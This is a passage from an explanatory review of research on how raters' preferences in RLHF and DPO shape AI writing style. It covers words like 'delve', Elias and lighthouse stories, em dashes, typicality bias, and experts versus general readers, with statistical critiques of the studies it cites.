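That test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made about 19 of them and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4 per cent, but the reported test compares this figure with zero instead of the relevant 50 per cent. The published z value of 33.2 implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95 per cent range from 49.3 to 55.5, which includes 50. The study therefore provides weaker evidence of a preference than its headline p-value suggests.

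A single use of "nuanced" adds more to a text's score than the average total for the high-scoring versions. Yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Participants therefore seemed, if anything, to dislike the word with the largest increase. They may have learned to associate it with chatbots, which Meta's raters would have had less reason to do. If not, something other than raters' taste must have made the word common.

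### How training magnifies a small preference

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a split of 52.4 to 47.6 means the two versions' scores differ by ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. The table shows how often a model that starts out equally likely to write either version would write the higher-scoring one if training reached the optimum. The outer columns use the ends of the 95 per cent range.

| β | If raters choose it 49.3% of the time | If 52.4% | If 55.5% |
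|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 52.4% | 55.5% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 72% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

With β at 0.1, a preference that almost nobody would notice becomes a clear habit, and with β at 0.02 the alternative nearly disappears. Training magnifies any error in the estimated preference just as much. If raters actually slightly preferred text without the suspect words, the same procedure would make those words rarer.

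A reward model first has to learn such a weak preference from noisy choices. It takes about 1,700 comparisons for a lean of 2.4 percentage points to reach twice its standard error. Large preference datasets contain many times that number, but most pairs differ far less in vocabulary than these 30 pairs, which Juzek and Ward picked for their contrast. A real reward model also responds to differences in accuracy, length and layout, which can easily outweigh a gap of 0.096.

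*Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) cites earlier work in which small biases in preference data towards certain formatting produced disproportionately large changes in model behaviour. No study in this group has yet tested this for individual words by training two models on preference data that differ only in how often responses containing the suspect words are preferred.

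### Whether "delve" came from Africa

A popular explanation attributes ChatGPT's vocabulary to where its raters live. In 2024 Alex Hern wrote in *The Guardian* that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. On this account, African workers supplied training examples in their own English, so the AI "writes slightly like an African".

Hern's claim has two parts, one about Nigerian English and one about how training transmitted it. The evidence on usage is mixed. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) measured how often "delve into" appears in a large collection of online news. The phrase was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English, and the Nigerian and Ghanaian varieties were not among the top users. Hern's claim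 is about business writing, so the news data doesn't directly refute it. Juzek and Ward's 2024 study found no variety of English in which its 21 words were especially common, but its samples were small, about a million words for most varieties.

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as frequent in a Nigerian corpus as in an American one, but the Nigerian figure comes from only five uses in about 400,000 words.

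Juzek and Ward's preference experiments don't show that African raters favoured "delve" either. They removed the word from the texts in their 2025 study, which also had no comparison group from Europe or North America and so can't show whether participants' taste was related to where they lived. The 2024 study tested "delve" with 201 participants in India. When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the version without the suspect words about 58 per cent of the time. For the other test pairs, they chose the version with the suspect words about 52 per cent of the time, which was not a statistically significant preference.

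The Indian participants may have rejected "delve" because they already associated it with ChatGPT, an association that the people who rated ChatGPT's early answers did not have. ChatGPT also wrote the test abstracts from prompts that required particular words, which could have made some of them clumsy. The result therefore doesn't show that the original raters disliked "delve", but it doesn't support the idea that they liked it either.

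Chooi used a change in the workforce as a natural experiment. Scale AI closed its rating platform in Nigeria between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, so Nigerian workers may have helped to train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1. He compared how often pairs of neighbouring words appeared in the models' answers and in two varieties of English, one of them Nigerian. The base models were similar, but post-training moved Llama 2 towards the Nigerian corpus and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2's chat version also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English does.

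This is the best evidence so far that a group of workers can leave traces of its English in a model. But Meta changed other things between the two models, including the worked examples. Chooi also acknowledges that the Nigerian and American corpora may differ in the kinds of text they contain. The Nigerian corpus is all written, while the word pairs that marked American English included "do you" and "and then", which are typical of conversation, so Llama 2 may have moved towards formal writing rather than towards Nigerian English.

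Chooi's counts for "delve" don't support the African explanation. The word appeared seven times in answers from Llama 2's chat version and 12 times in a similar-sized sample from Llama 3.1. He considers these numbers too small to settle the question.

When the investor Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such vocabulary at school. Ugwuanyi argues that the public singled out "delve" partly because of prejudice about whose English counts as normal, since other words ranked higher on lists of terms typical of ChatGPT.

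### The pull of the familiar

Raters could also narrow a model's style without favouring any particular word, if they tend to prefer text that seems familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency typicality bias. It draws on psychological research suggesting that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text that is easy to process seems truer and better.

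"Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" argues that typicality bias contributes to mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few similar ones. In the paper's example, a user asks a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times, and each time it answers that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

Their model of a rater's reward has a part for the answer's true quality and a part for its familiarity:

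r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's true quality, and the researchers use the reference model's probability, π_ref(y|x), as a measure of how typical the text is. α sets how much typicality matters, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the request, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same request.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum multiplies the reference model's probability by exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

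π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

Without typicality bias, the exponent on the reference model's probability is one. Any positive bias α makes it larger, which makes already common answers more common at the expense of the rest. When several answers are equally good, as often happens with jokes and stories, familiarity determines which one the model is most likely to produce.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores, and measured how strongly the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero.

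Suppose a reference model can write only the two rain poems and writes the rhymed one 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that raters consider the poems equally good apart from typicality. With α at 0.57 and β at 1, the exponent is 1.57 and the rhymed poem's share rises to 0.6^1.57 / (0.6^1.57 + 0.4^1.57), or about 65 per cent. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the share is about 94 per cent.

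The same process could turn a rare choice into a favourite. Suppose a model names its hero Elias in 2 per cent of stories and uses each of 98 other names in 1 per cent. With an exponent of 6.7, Elias would appear in just over half of the stories.

These examples probably exaggerate the effect. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but *Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average equals only 0.0057 on the total log-probability. With β at 0.1, the exponent is about 1.06, and the rhymed poem's share rises only from 60 to 60.6 per cent. The effect can still matter when whole answers differ greatly in probability. An answer that was 10,000 times as probable as another becomes about 17,000 times as probable.

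The estimate may also include some real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may well be easier to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective, so a rater who prefers typical text is sometimes right.

Typicality bias does not easily explain the rise of "nuanced", which Llama's base model hardly ever used. Sharpening makes rare choices rarer unless they are the most common among many alternatives. But the reference model in preference training has usually already been trained on worked examples. If those examples introduced a new habit, typicality bias could strengthen it.

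### Asking for several answers

If training has made unusual answers unlikely without erasing them, a different request might bring them back. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. They argue that a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical one, but that even its most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes has to include variety.

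In creative writing, the method raised diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times its usual level and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Human ratings improved by about 26 per cent. More capable models benefited more from the method.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested a version of this on names, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Normally, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had a 7.3 per cent chance of sharing a name. The researchers had the models write stories with blanks for the names, then suggest several sets of names with probabilities. This reduced repetition by 89 per cent. When a program also kept count of the names and steered away from those already used, the chance of a match fell to 0.4 per cent.

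Banning the usual names worked badly, because the models repeated other names instead, many of which no real person seems to have. This suggests that the repetition has little to do with anyone liking the name Elias. If that were the cause, banning the name should have left the others as varied as before.

### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced one of these habits back into the training data. They gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five slightly different prompts for a story, using each prompt 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 per cent and a character called Elias in 26.5 per cent. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's model were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

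Human fiction doesn't explain how often the models use the name "Elias", which was about 900 times as frequent in their stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. The name was also rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3, an Allen Institute model whose training data is public.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data. Only 3,053, or just under 4 per cent, used any of the 11 words. The words were more concentrated in the later stages of post-training.

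| Stage of post-training | Stories | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Preference training and reinforcement learning magnify differences, so a small share of the data could have had a large effect. But about two-thirds of the stories with these words were among the worked examples, so the habit may have started there. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning answers in the preference pairs. If lighthouse stories were equally common among the losing answers, the pairs did not train the model to favor them.

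Nobody has retrained OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappears, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues go too far when they describe this work as an end-to-end attribution of the habit to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno themselves conclude that the frequency of the words in the training data can't explain how often the model uses them.

They suspect safety played a role. Many of the other post-training stories were fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contained adult material, which developers usually discourage. A story about a lonely lighthouse keeper avoids both problems. If they are right, the lighthouse could have become a default because it was permissible, even if no rater particularly enjoyed it.

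It's also unclear how much of the data reflects human choices. Hamilton and Mimno don't report the share, and it can't be calculated exactly from their breakdown by source. About three-quarters of the stories came from datasets derived from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. In these datasets, chatbots wrote the stories in response to people's requests. Another source, UltraFeedback, contains preferences recorded by GPT-4. Several other sources have names that refer to language models.

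In the stage totals, preference pairs account for only about 550 of the 3,053 stories with the 11 words, or 18 per cent. That share would reflect direct human choices only if people had picked every winner, and the real share is probably much smaller.

Models could still have learned human taste indirectly, from another model's writing. OpenAI's raters influenced how ChatGPT writes, ChatGPT's stories entered the WildChat dataset, and developers elsewhere trained on them. Such copying could help explain why models from four organisations tell similar stories. If so, hiring new raters might not change a habit that a model had already learned from another company's chatbot.

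### Em dashes

Readers often treat the em dash, the long dash that can replace a comma or a colon, as a sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how often 12 models used it in essays on everyday subjects. The table gives some of his results in em dashes per 1,000 words, first for an ordinary request and then for one that asked for plain paragraphs without headings, bullet points or bold text.

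| Writer | Ordinary request | Plain paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Eight human essays | 3.23 | n/a |

The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 dashes per 1,000 words, so even GPT-4.1 used them no more often than some people do. But its dashes were unusually hard to suppress. In a separate test, it still used 3.86 per 1,000 words when Freeburg told it not to use any.

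Freeburg traces models' em dash habit to markdown, a simple way of formatting web text in which dashes and other symbols mark lists and divisions. Models train on a great deal of it before any rater sees their answers. He suggests that they learn to separate ideas with dashes, and that raters who like well-organised prose then reward this. Models still use em dashes when asked for plain paragraphs because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation.

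Freeburg's direct test of this idea was small. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words and the instruct version none, so in this case post-training removed the habit. He acknowledges that his theory is hard to disprove, because a high rate can be explained by post-training that strengthened the habit and a low rate by post-training that suppressed it. He also mentions rival explanations, including the many dashes in digitised nineteenth-century books and the possibility that raters think dashes look educated.

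Models from different companies punctuate differently, so training on similar web text doesn't fully determine a finished model's punctuation. Raters may not be the cause of these differences, because companies also use different worked examples and can set a style deliberately. Freeburg reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 could reflect a similar decision.

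### When training adds variety

Post-training doesn't always make a model more repetitive. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same request match. For a model that writes the rhymed rain poem 60 per cent of the time and the unrhymed one 40 per cent, the chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent. At 94 to 6, it is about 89 per cent. Dividing the model's chance of a match by the chance for human answers gives a ratio above one if the model is too repetitive and below one if it is too varied.

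The team trained four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four were too repetitive, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough human answers, all four models' ratios came close to one. For programming problems, the team compared the structure of the code. The models' ratios there started between 0.74 and 1.64, some below the human level and some above it, and training moved them towards it.

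This result counts against the idea that further training always makes a language model repetitive, although survey answers and code are very different from fiction, and the training used worked examples without any preference data. Skobelev and colleagues also review conflicting findings about when models lose variety. In some model families the largest loss occurs during training on worked examples, and in others during DPO. One study found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

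Training on more of people's stories should bring a model that imitates them closer to their full range. Preference training with a small β still favours a narrow range of answers, and more comparisons from the same raters would only identify that range more precisely.

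## Experts and ordinary readers disagree about creative work

Vendors have begun to recruit screenwriters and playwrights as raters. This can change a model's style only if they choose differently from other people, and several experiments suggest that they do. General readers often like machine-written stories and poems at least as much as human ones, while critics and trained writers have usually preferred the work of professionals. How much the two groups disagree depends on which model wrote the text.

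### Conflicting results

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combines five datasets in which 101 people judged 1,471 short stories and film synopses. The table shows how often readers favoured the AI texts in four of the datasets.

| AI writer | Human writers | Judges | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, a small model from before ChatGPT, trained on synopses | Average writers | 68 business students | 57.6% |
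| 12 models available in 2023 | Writing students | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
| GPT-4 | The novelist Patricio Pron | 6 critics | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

The AI's share falls as the judges become more expert, but the human writers also get better. No critic judged the average writers' synopses, and no business student read the *New Yorker* stories, so these four results alone can't show whether the more expert judges or the better writers caused the drop.

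A study of poetry suggests that ratings of creative work depend on who gives them. According to *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), non-expert readers rated poems by GPT-3.5 above those of canonical poets on several qualities, including rhythm and beauty. They were also more likely to think that a person had written the GPT-3.5 poems. The human poets included Shakespeare, so weak competition doesn't explain the result.

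Readers' judgements also depend on the question they are asked, because people can enjoy a story without thinking it is good. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), participants found the AI story more enjoyable than the human one in 67 per cent of comparisons. When participants who associated kitsch with fluent writing considered the AI story kitschier, they enjoyed it more 80 per cent of the time. For participants who understood kitsch as bad art, the figure was 29 per cent. A rater asked which story is "better" may therefore answer differently from one asked which was more fun to read.

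### What each reader seems to value

Marco and colleagues suspected that the earlier studies conflicted because readers value different things. They took 17 measurements of every text, such as the average length of its sentences, the variety of its vocabulary, how widely its topics ranged and how much its emotional tone varied. They also measured how predictable the text was to a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. Their starting point was a simple formula for how much reader j likes text x:

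U_j(x) = w_j1 x_1 + w_j2 x_2 + … + w_j17 x_17

The numbers x_1 to x_17 are the text's measurements, and each w is the importance that this reader gives to one of them.

To fit the weights, the researchers first rescaled each reader's scores so that the lowest became zero and the highest one. They then paired all the texts that the reader had scored differently. If the two rain poems had been in the data and a reader had preferred the washing-line poem, they would have subtracted the rhymed poem's measurements from the washing-line poem's and labelled the result a win. For each reader, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict wins from these differences. It predicted choices better than a simple weighted sum. They measured a feature's importance by how much it helped the trees separate wins from losses.

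The team then grouped readers whose forests relied on similar features, without using information about who was an expert. Two groups emerged, the first made up mainly of business students and crowd workers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The AI synopses that the business students often liked had longer sentences and more varied words, but still scored as easier to read.

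The second group was mainly critics and professional writers. Their choices depended more on the range of topics, the rhythm of the sentences and changes in emotional tone. The human-written stories they favoured were less cheerful on average and had looser connections between neighbouring sentences. Literature students were spread across both groups.

This explanation may be incomplete, because each reader judged only one collection of texts, and a forest can learn only from the differences within that collection. If the critics preferred Pron to GPT-4 because he was funnier, for example, none of the 17 measurements would capture that. The forest would instead link their preference to whatever measured features happened to distinguish the two, such as Pron's less cheerful tone. The two groups could therefore reflect what people read as well as what they like. Marco and colleagues acknowledge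 that their data can't establish which features caused a preference.

### Two groups of readers, the same texts

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) avoided this problem by giving both kinds of reader the same texts. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in the United States, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 samples of each author's work. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

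In a second test, the team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

| Question | Judges | Models with samples only | GPT-4o trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Writers | 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General readers | 57% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Writers | 29% | 74% |
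| Which is closer to the author's style? | General readers | 51% | 80% |

The published results are odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than percentages would. If p is the chance of choosing the AI excerpt, the published number is (p/(1 − p))². The writers' odds ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means they chose the AI excerpt about 27 per cent of the time.

Majority voting also makes the expert writers look more united than they were. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 general readers. It reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases, based on the majority verdict of three experts on each pair. Individual experts chose the human excerpt only about 73 per cent of the time.

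The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers praised excerpts that flowed well or were easy to follow, which fits the typicality bias described earlier. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace was famous for long sentences. The writers were more likely to quote particular lines and discuss the narrator's voice or what an image contributed to the theme. But one writer, on learning that they had preferred AI excerpts, admitted to "looking primarily for just readability".

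Differences in effort may explain some of the gap. The writers received $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The team excluded general readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading even two 200-word excerpts takes 100 seconds at 240 words a minute. A general reader could have skimmed every pair and stayed in the study, although having to explain each choice would have made this harder.

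The writers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. On a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is perfect agreement, the writers reached 0.41 for the quality of the first set of excerpts, and general readers reached 0.08. General readers may have had many different tastes, or they may have chosen almost at random. Nobody asked them to judge the same pairs again, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. But a much larger group has also shown a slight preference for AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI's.

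### Originality and sense

Professional writers often don't consider unusual wording creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 of them to examine short expressions in fiction from *The New Yorker* and in passages by language models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. Among the quarter of expressions whose wording was most unusual compared with the models' training text, about 91 per cent of the judgments were that the expression wasn't creative. GPT-5, for example, wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is original but didn't make sense to the writers in context.

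To compare experts with the crowd, Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count original and ill-fitting expressions in texts that people had already compared. They estimated how well each count, adjusted for length, predicted which text people chose. A positive coefficient means people tended to choose the text with more of those expressions.

| Judges | Coefficient for original expressions | Coefficient for ill-fitting expressions |
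|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 0.63 (p = 0.014) | −0.05 (p = 0.83) |
| Crowd | 0.21 (p = 0.054) | −0.26 (p = 0.020) |

On these numbers, experts reward originality more and the crowd penalizes expressions that don't fit. But the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, because the two originality coefficients differ by 0.42, only about 1.5 times the standard error of that difference. The groups also judged different material. The experts compared human and AI imitations of famous authors, while the crowd compared two chatbots' answers on a public voting site. GPT-5 was also bad at finding the expressions that human writers considered ill-fitting, so the experts' coefficient of −0.05 doesn't show that they tolerate such expressions.

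### Whether reward models can predict creative judgments

Hiring experts would help little if reward models couldn't learn from their choices. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing reward models could predict which of two texts trained raters would prefer when neither contained obvious mistakes. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres ranging from poetry and fiction to advertisements. Twenty models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the texts.

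An automatic filter first removed about 15 per cent of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or failure to follow the request. Eleven raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant a text was creative and good enough to publish, and a 2 meant it was competent but predictable. The raters trained for eight hours, practising on 50 agreed examples and discussing any disagreements.

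The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. The length rule was loose, since the winning texts in English averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. The medians were closer, at about 962 and 792.

The other two rules removed the most contested pairs. One removed any pair where one rater preferred the first text, another preferred the second and a third scored them equally. The other removed pairs with nearly equal scores. The rain poems might well have failed these tests, although choosing between them depends on taste. WritingPreferenceBench therefore covers the easier cases, where trained raters mostly agree.

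The researchers tested reward models that output only a score, as in standard RLHF, and reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. They also asked general-purpose language models to pick the better text. The table gives the average accuracy of each type, with the range in brackets. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Type of model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
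| Four reward models that give only a score | 52.3% (46.8–62.6) | 53.1% (51.2–55.6) |
| Three reward models that give reasons first | 67.0% (56.8–81.8) | 62.1% (50.3–73.3) |
| 14 general-purpose models | 55.5% (46.4–68.7) | 52.0% (42.0–62.7) |

Ying and colleagues contrast 52.7 per cent for the first type with 81.8 per cent for the second, but the higher figure is the English result of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The three models of the second type averaged about 65 per cent over both languages. Writing out reasons isn't enough by itself either, since OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 48.1 per cent in English.

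The average for the score-only models is also less informative than it looks, because one of the four, AceMath, was built to judge mathematics. Its English results are also identical to those of the much larger Skywork-Gemma model in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. RM-Mistral-7B reached 62.6 per cent in English, far above what chance would produce over 1,200 pairs, so a standard reward model can learn something about these raters' taste.

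A reward model with a low score may still have learned some people's taste. The raters' scale put creative texts above competent but predictable ones. A reward model trained on the choices of people who like predictable stories would often disagree with these raters, even if it predicted those people's choices perfectly.

The models weren't consistently better in either language. AceMath did better in Chinese, while the strongest reward model did better in English. This comparison can't show how Chinese- and English-speaking readers differ, because the two groups of raters judged different texts. Some genre results also rest on very few pairs. Among the score-only models, accuracy on Chinese poetry ranged from 18.2 per cent for AceMath to 81.8 per cent for Skywork-Gemma, but these percentages match two and nine correct answers out of 11.

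Newer general-purpose models have improved little on this task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 on a sample of 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Their average accuracy was about 58 per cent.

### Training on writers' edits and books

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited to remove clichés, needless explanation and other faults. They treated each edited paragraph as better than its original, so the writers never had to choose between two bad drafts. The best reward model agreed with human judgments, most of them by experts, on 74 per cent of a separate set of 4,729 comparisons. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and o1 did little better than chance.

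The team then had a language model produce several edited versions of its own draft and used the reward model to pick the best. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's rankings 66 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. A reward model trained on expert edits can therefore select prose that experts tend to prefer. But every training pair set an AI draft against its corrected version, so the reward model may have learned to recognise common faults in AI writing without learning much about what makes a good story. Saakyan and colleagues found some evidence that it had learned more, because passages with higher scores also contained more expressions that their writers considered creative.

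Training on novelists' books had a larger effect, raising the share of MFA-trained writers who preferred the AI excerpt from 27 to 58 per cent. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts from models that had only samples as AI-written, but 3 per cent of those from models trained on books. Among the excerpts from models that had only samples, the higher the detector's score for AI authorship, the less the writers liked the excerpt. The density of clichés explained about 16 per cent of this relationship, which largely disappeared after training on books.

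Neither experiment isolated how the choice of judges affects what a model learns. In the books experiment, GPT-4o learned from published prose without any preference data, and general readers liked the result more than the writers did. In the edits experiment, the reward model selected among finished drafts but wasn't used to retrain the language model. A direct test would ask writers and general readers to judge the same pairs of texts, then train a separate copy of the same model on each group's choices.

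The models from such a test might differ less than the two groups' opinions suggest. Where writers and general readers both preferred GPT-4o's imitation of a novelist, their choices would push a model in the same direction. The choice of raters would matter most for the ordinary chatbot style, which the writers disliked and the general readers slightly preferred.

### The taste behind an image filter

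One small group's taste has affected the training of an image generator on a very large scale. In 2022, LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, released a program that predicts how much people will like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION used it to choose images from its collection of 5.86 billion, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the selection. The group's taste therefore influenced which images Stable Diffusion learned from, before anyone compared its outputs.

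Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the predictor's scores came from. About 60 per cent of the rated images came from an English-language photography competition website, whose members voted on them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34 per cent were AI-generated images rated by 294 volunteers, mostly AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87 per cent of those ratings. Eighteen LAION volunteers rated the rest. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, decided how to combine the three sources by his own "subjective taste".

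The team then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a separate collection of mostly Western painting, 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, passed the threshold, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of the 479 by Salvador Dalí.

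Taylor and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, Western standards. The predictor's tendency to give flat, realistic pictures higher scores could also explain much of it. Only one of 37,709 objects in the museum's department of European sculpture and decorative arts scored 6.5 or more, and none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images did. Most of the training images were photographs, so low scores for statues and cubist paintings are not surprising. Whatever the cause, a developer who keeps only high-scoring images will discard nearly all of these works.

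The researchers who collected the competition data kept the full spread of votes and noticed that images with unusually divided votes were often unconventional. LAION's predictor learned only the average vote, so it couldn't distinguish a picture that some photographers loved and others hated from one that everybody found mediocre.

### Better perception or one group's taste

Preferring experts as raters makes most sense if they notice things other people miss. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1757 that practice and comparison make some people better judges of art. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

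In 1979, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued instead that taste follows education and social background, and that a liking for difficult art helps mark a person's social position. He drew on surveys of people in France. Chakrabarty and Dhillon make a related point about their own field, citing the literary critic Mark McGurl. He argued that American writing programmes changed what writers regard as good, from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the following decades.

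The MFA-trained writers fit both accounts. They disliked excerpts with more clichés, which a program could count independently, so they were responding to something real in the text, like the key in Hume's barrel. But counting clichés doesn't establish that they make a story worse. Someone who reads little fiction may never have seen a clichéd phrase before, and another reader may enjoy it because it is familiar.

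The writers were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and came from a handful of competitive programmes, so they could have agreed with one another because they had learned to notice the same faults or only because they had learned the same taste. The critics who chose Pron over GPT-4 were editors, scholars and teachers, which suggests that the preference for professional writing isn't confined to MFA programmes. But these critics also belonged to the literary world, and GPT-4 is a much weaker writer than the models of 2026.

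A developer could learn more about these disagreements by having experts from several literary traditions judge the same texts, and by asking every judge to mark the lines that decided their choice. A general reader who changes their mind after an expert points out a contradiction in the plot had probably missed it, while one who understands the expert's objection and still prefers the same text has different tastes from the expert.

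## How raters' moral judgments reach the model

When a rater picks the kinder or less prejudiced of two replies, that moral judgment enters the preference data just as a taste for rhyme does. Experiments show such judgments can change a model, though the measured differences between groups of raters are small. Reward models also inherit leanings from the language models they are built on.

### Models trained on separate groups' ratings

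Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's replies to questions about gender. Each person rated five replies on five scales (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), giving 27,375 ratings. The team then used DPO to train separate copies of seven language models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

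| Groups compared | Difference in the people's ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, on toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating were 18% lower | Men's models scored 0.035 higher |
| Conservatives and liberals, on emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds were 27% higher | Conservatives' models scored 0.049 lower |
| Black and White participants, on emotional awareness | Black participants' odds were 44% higher | Black participants' models scored 0.046 lower |

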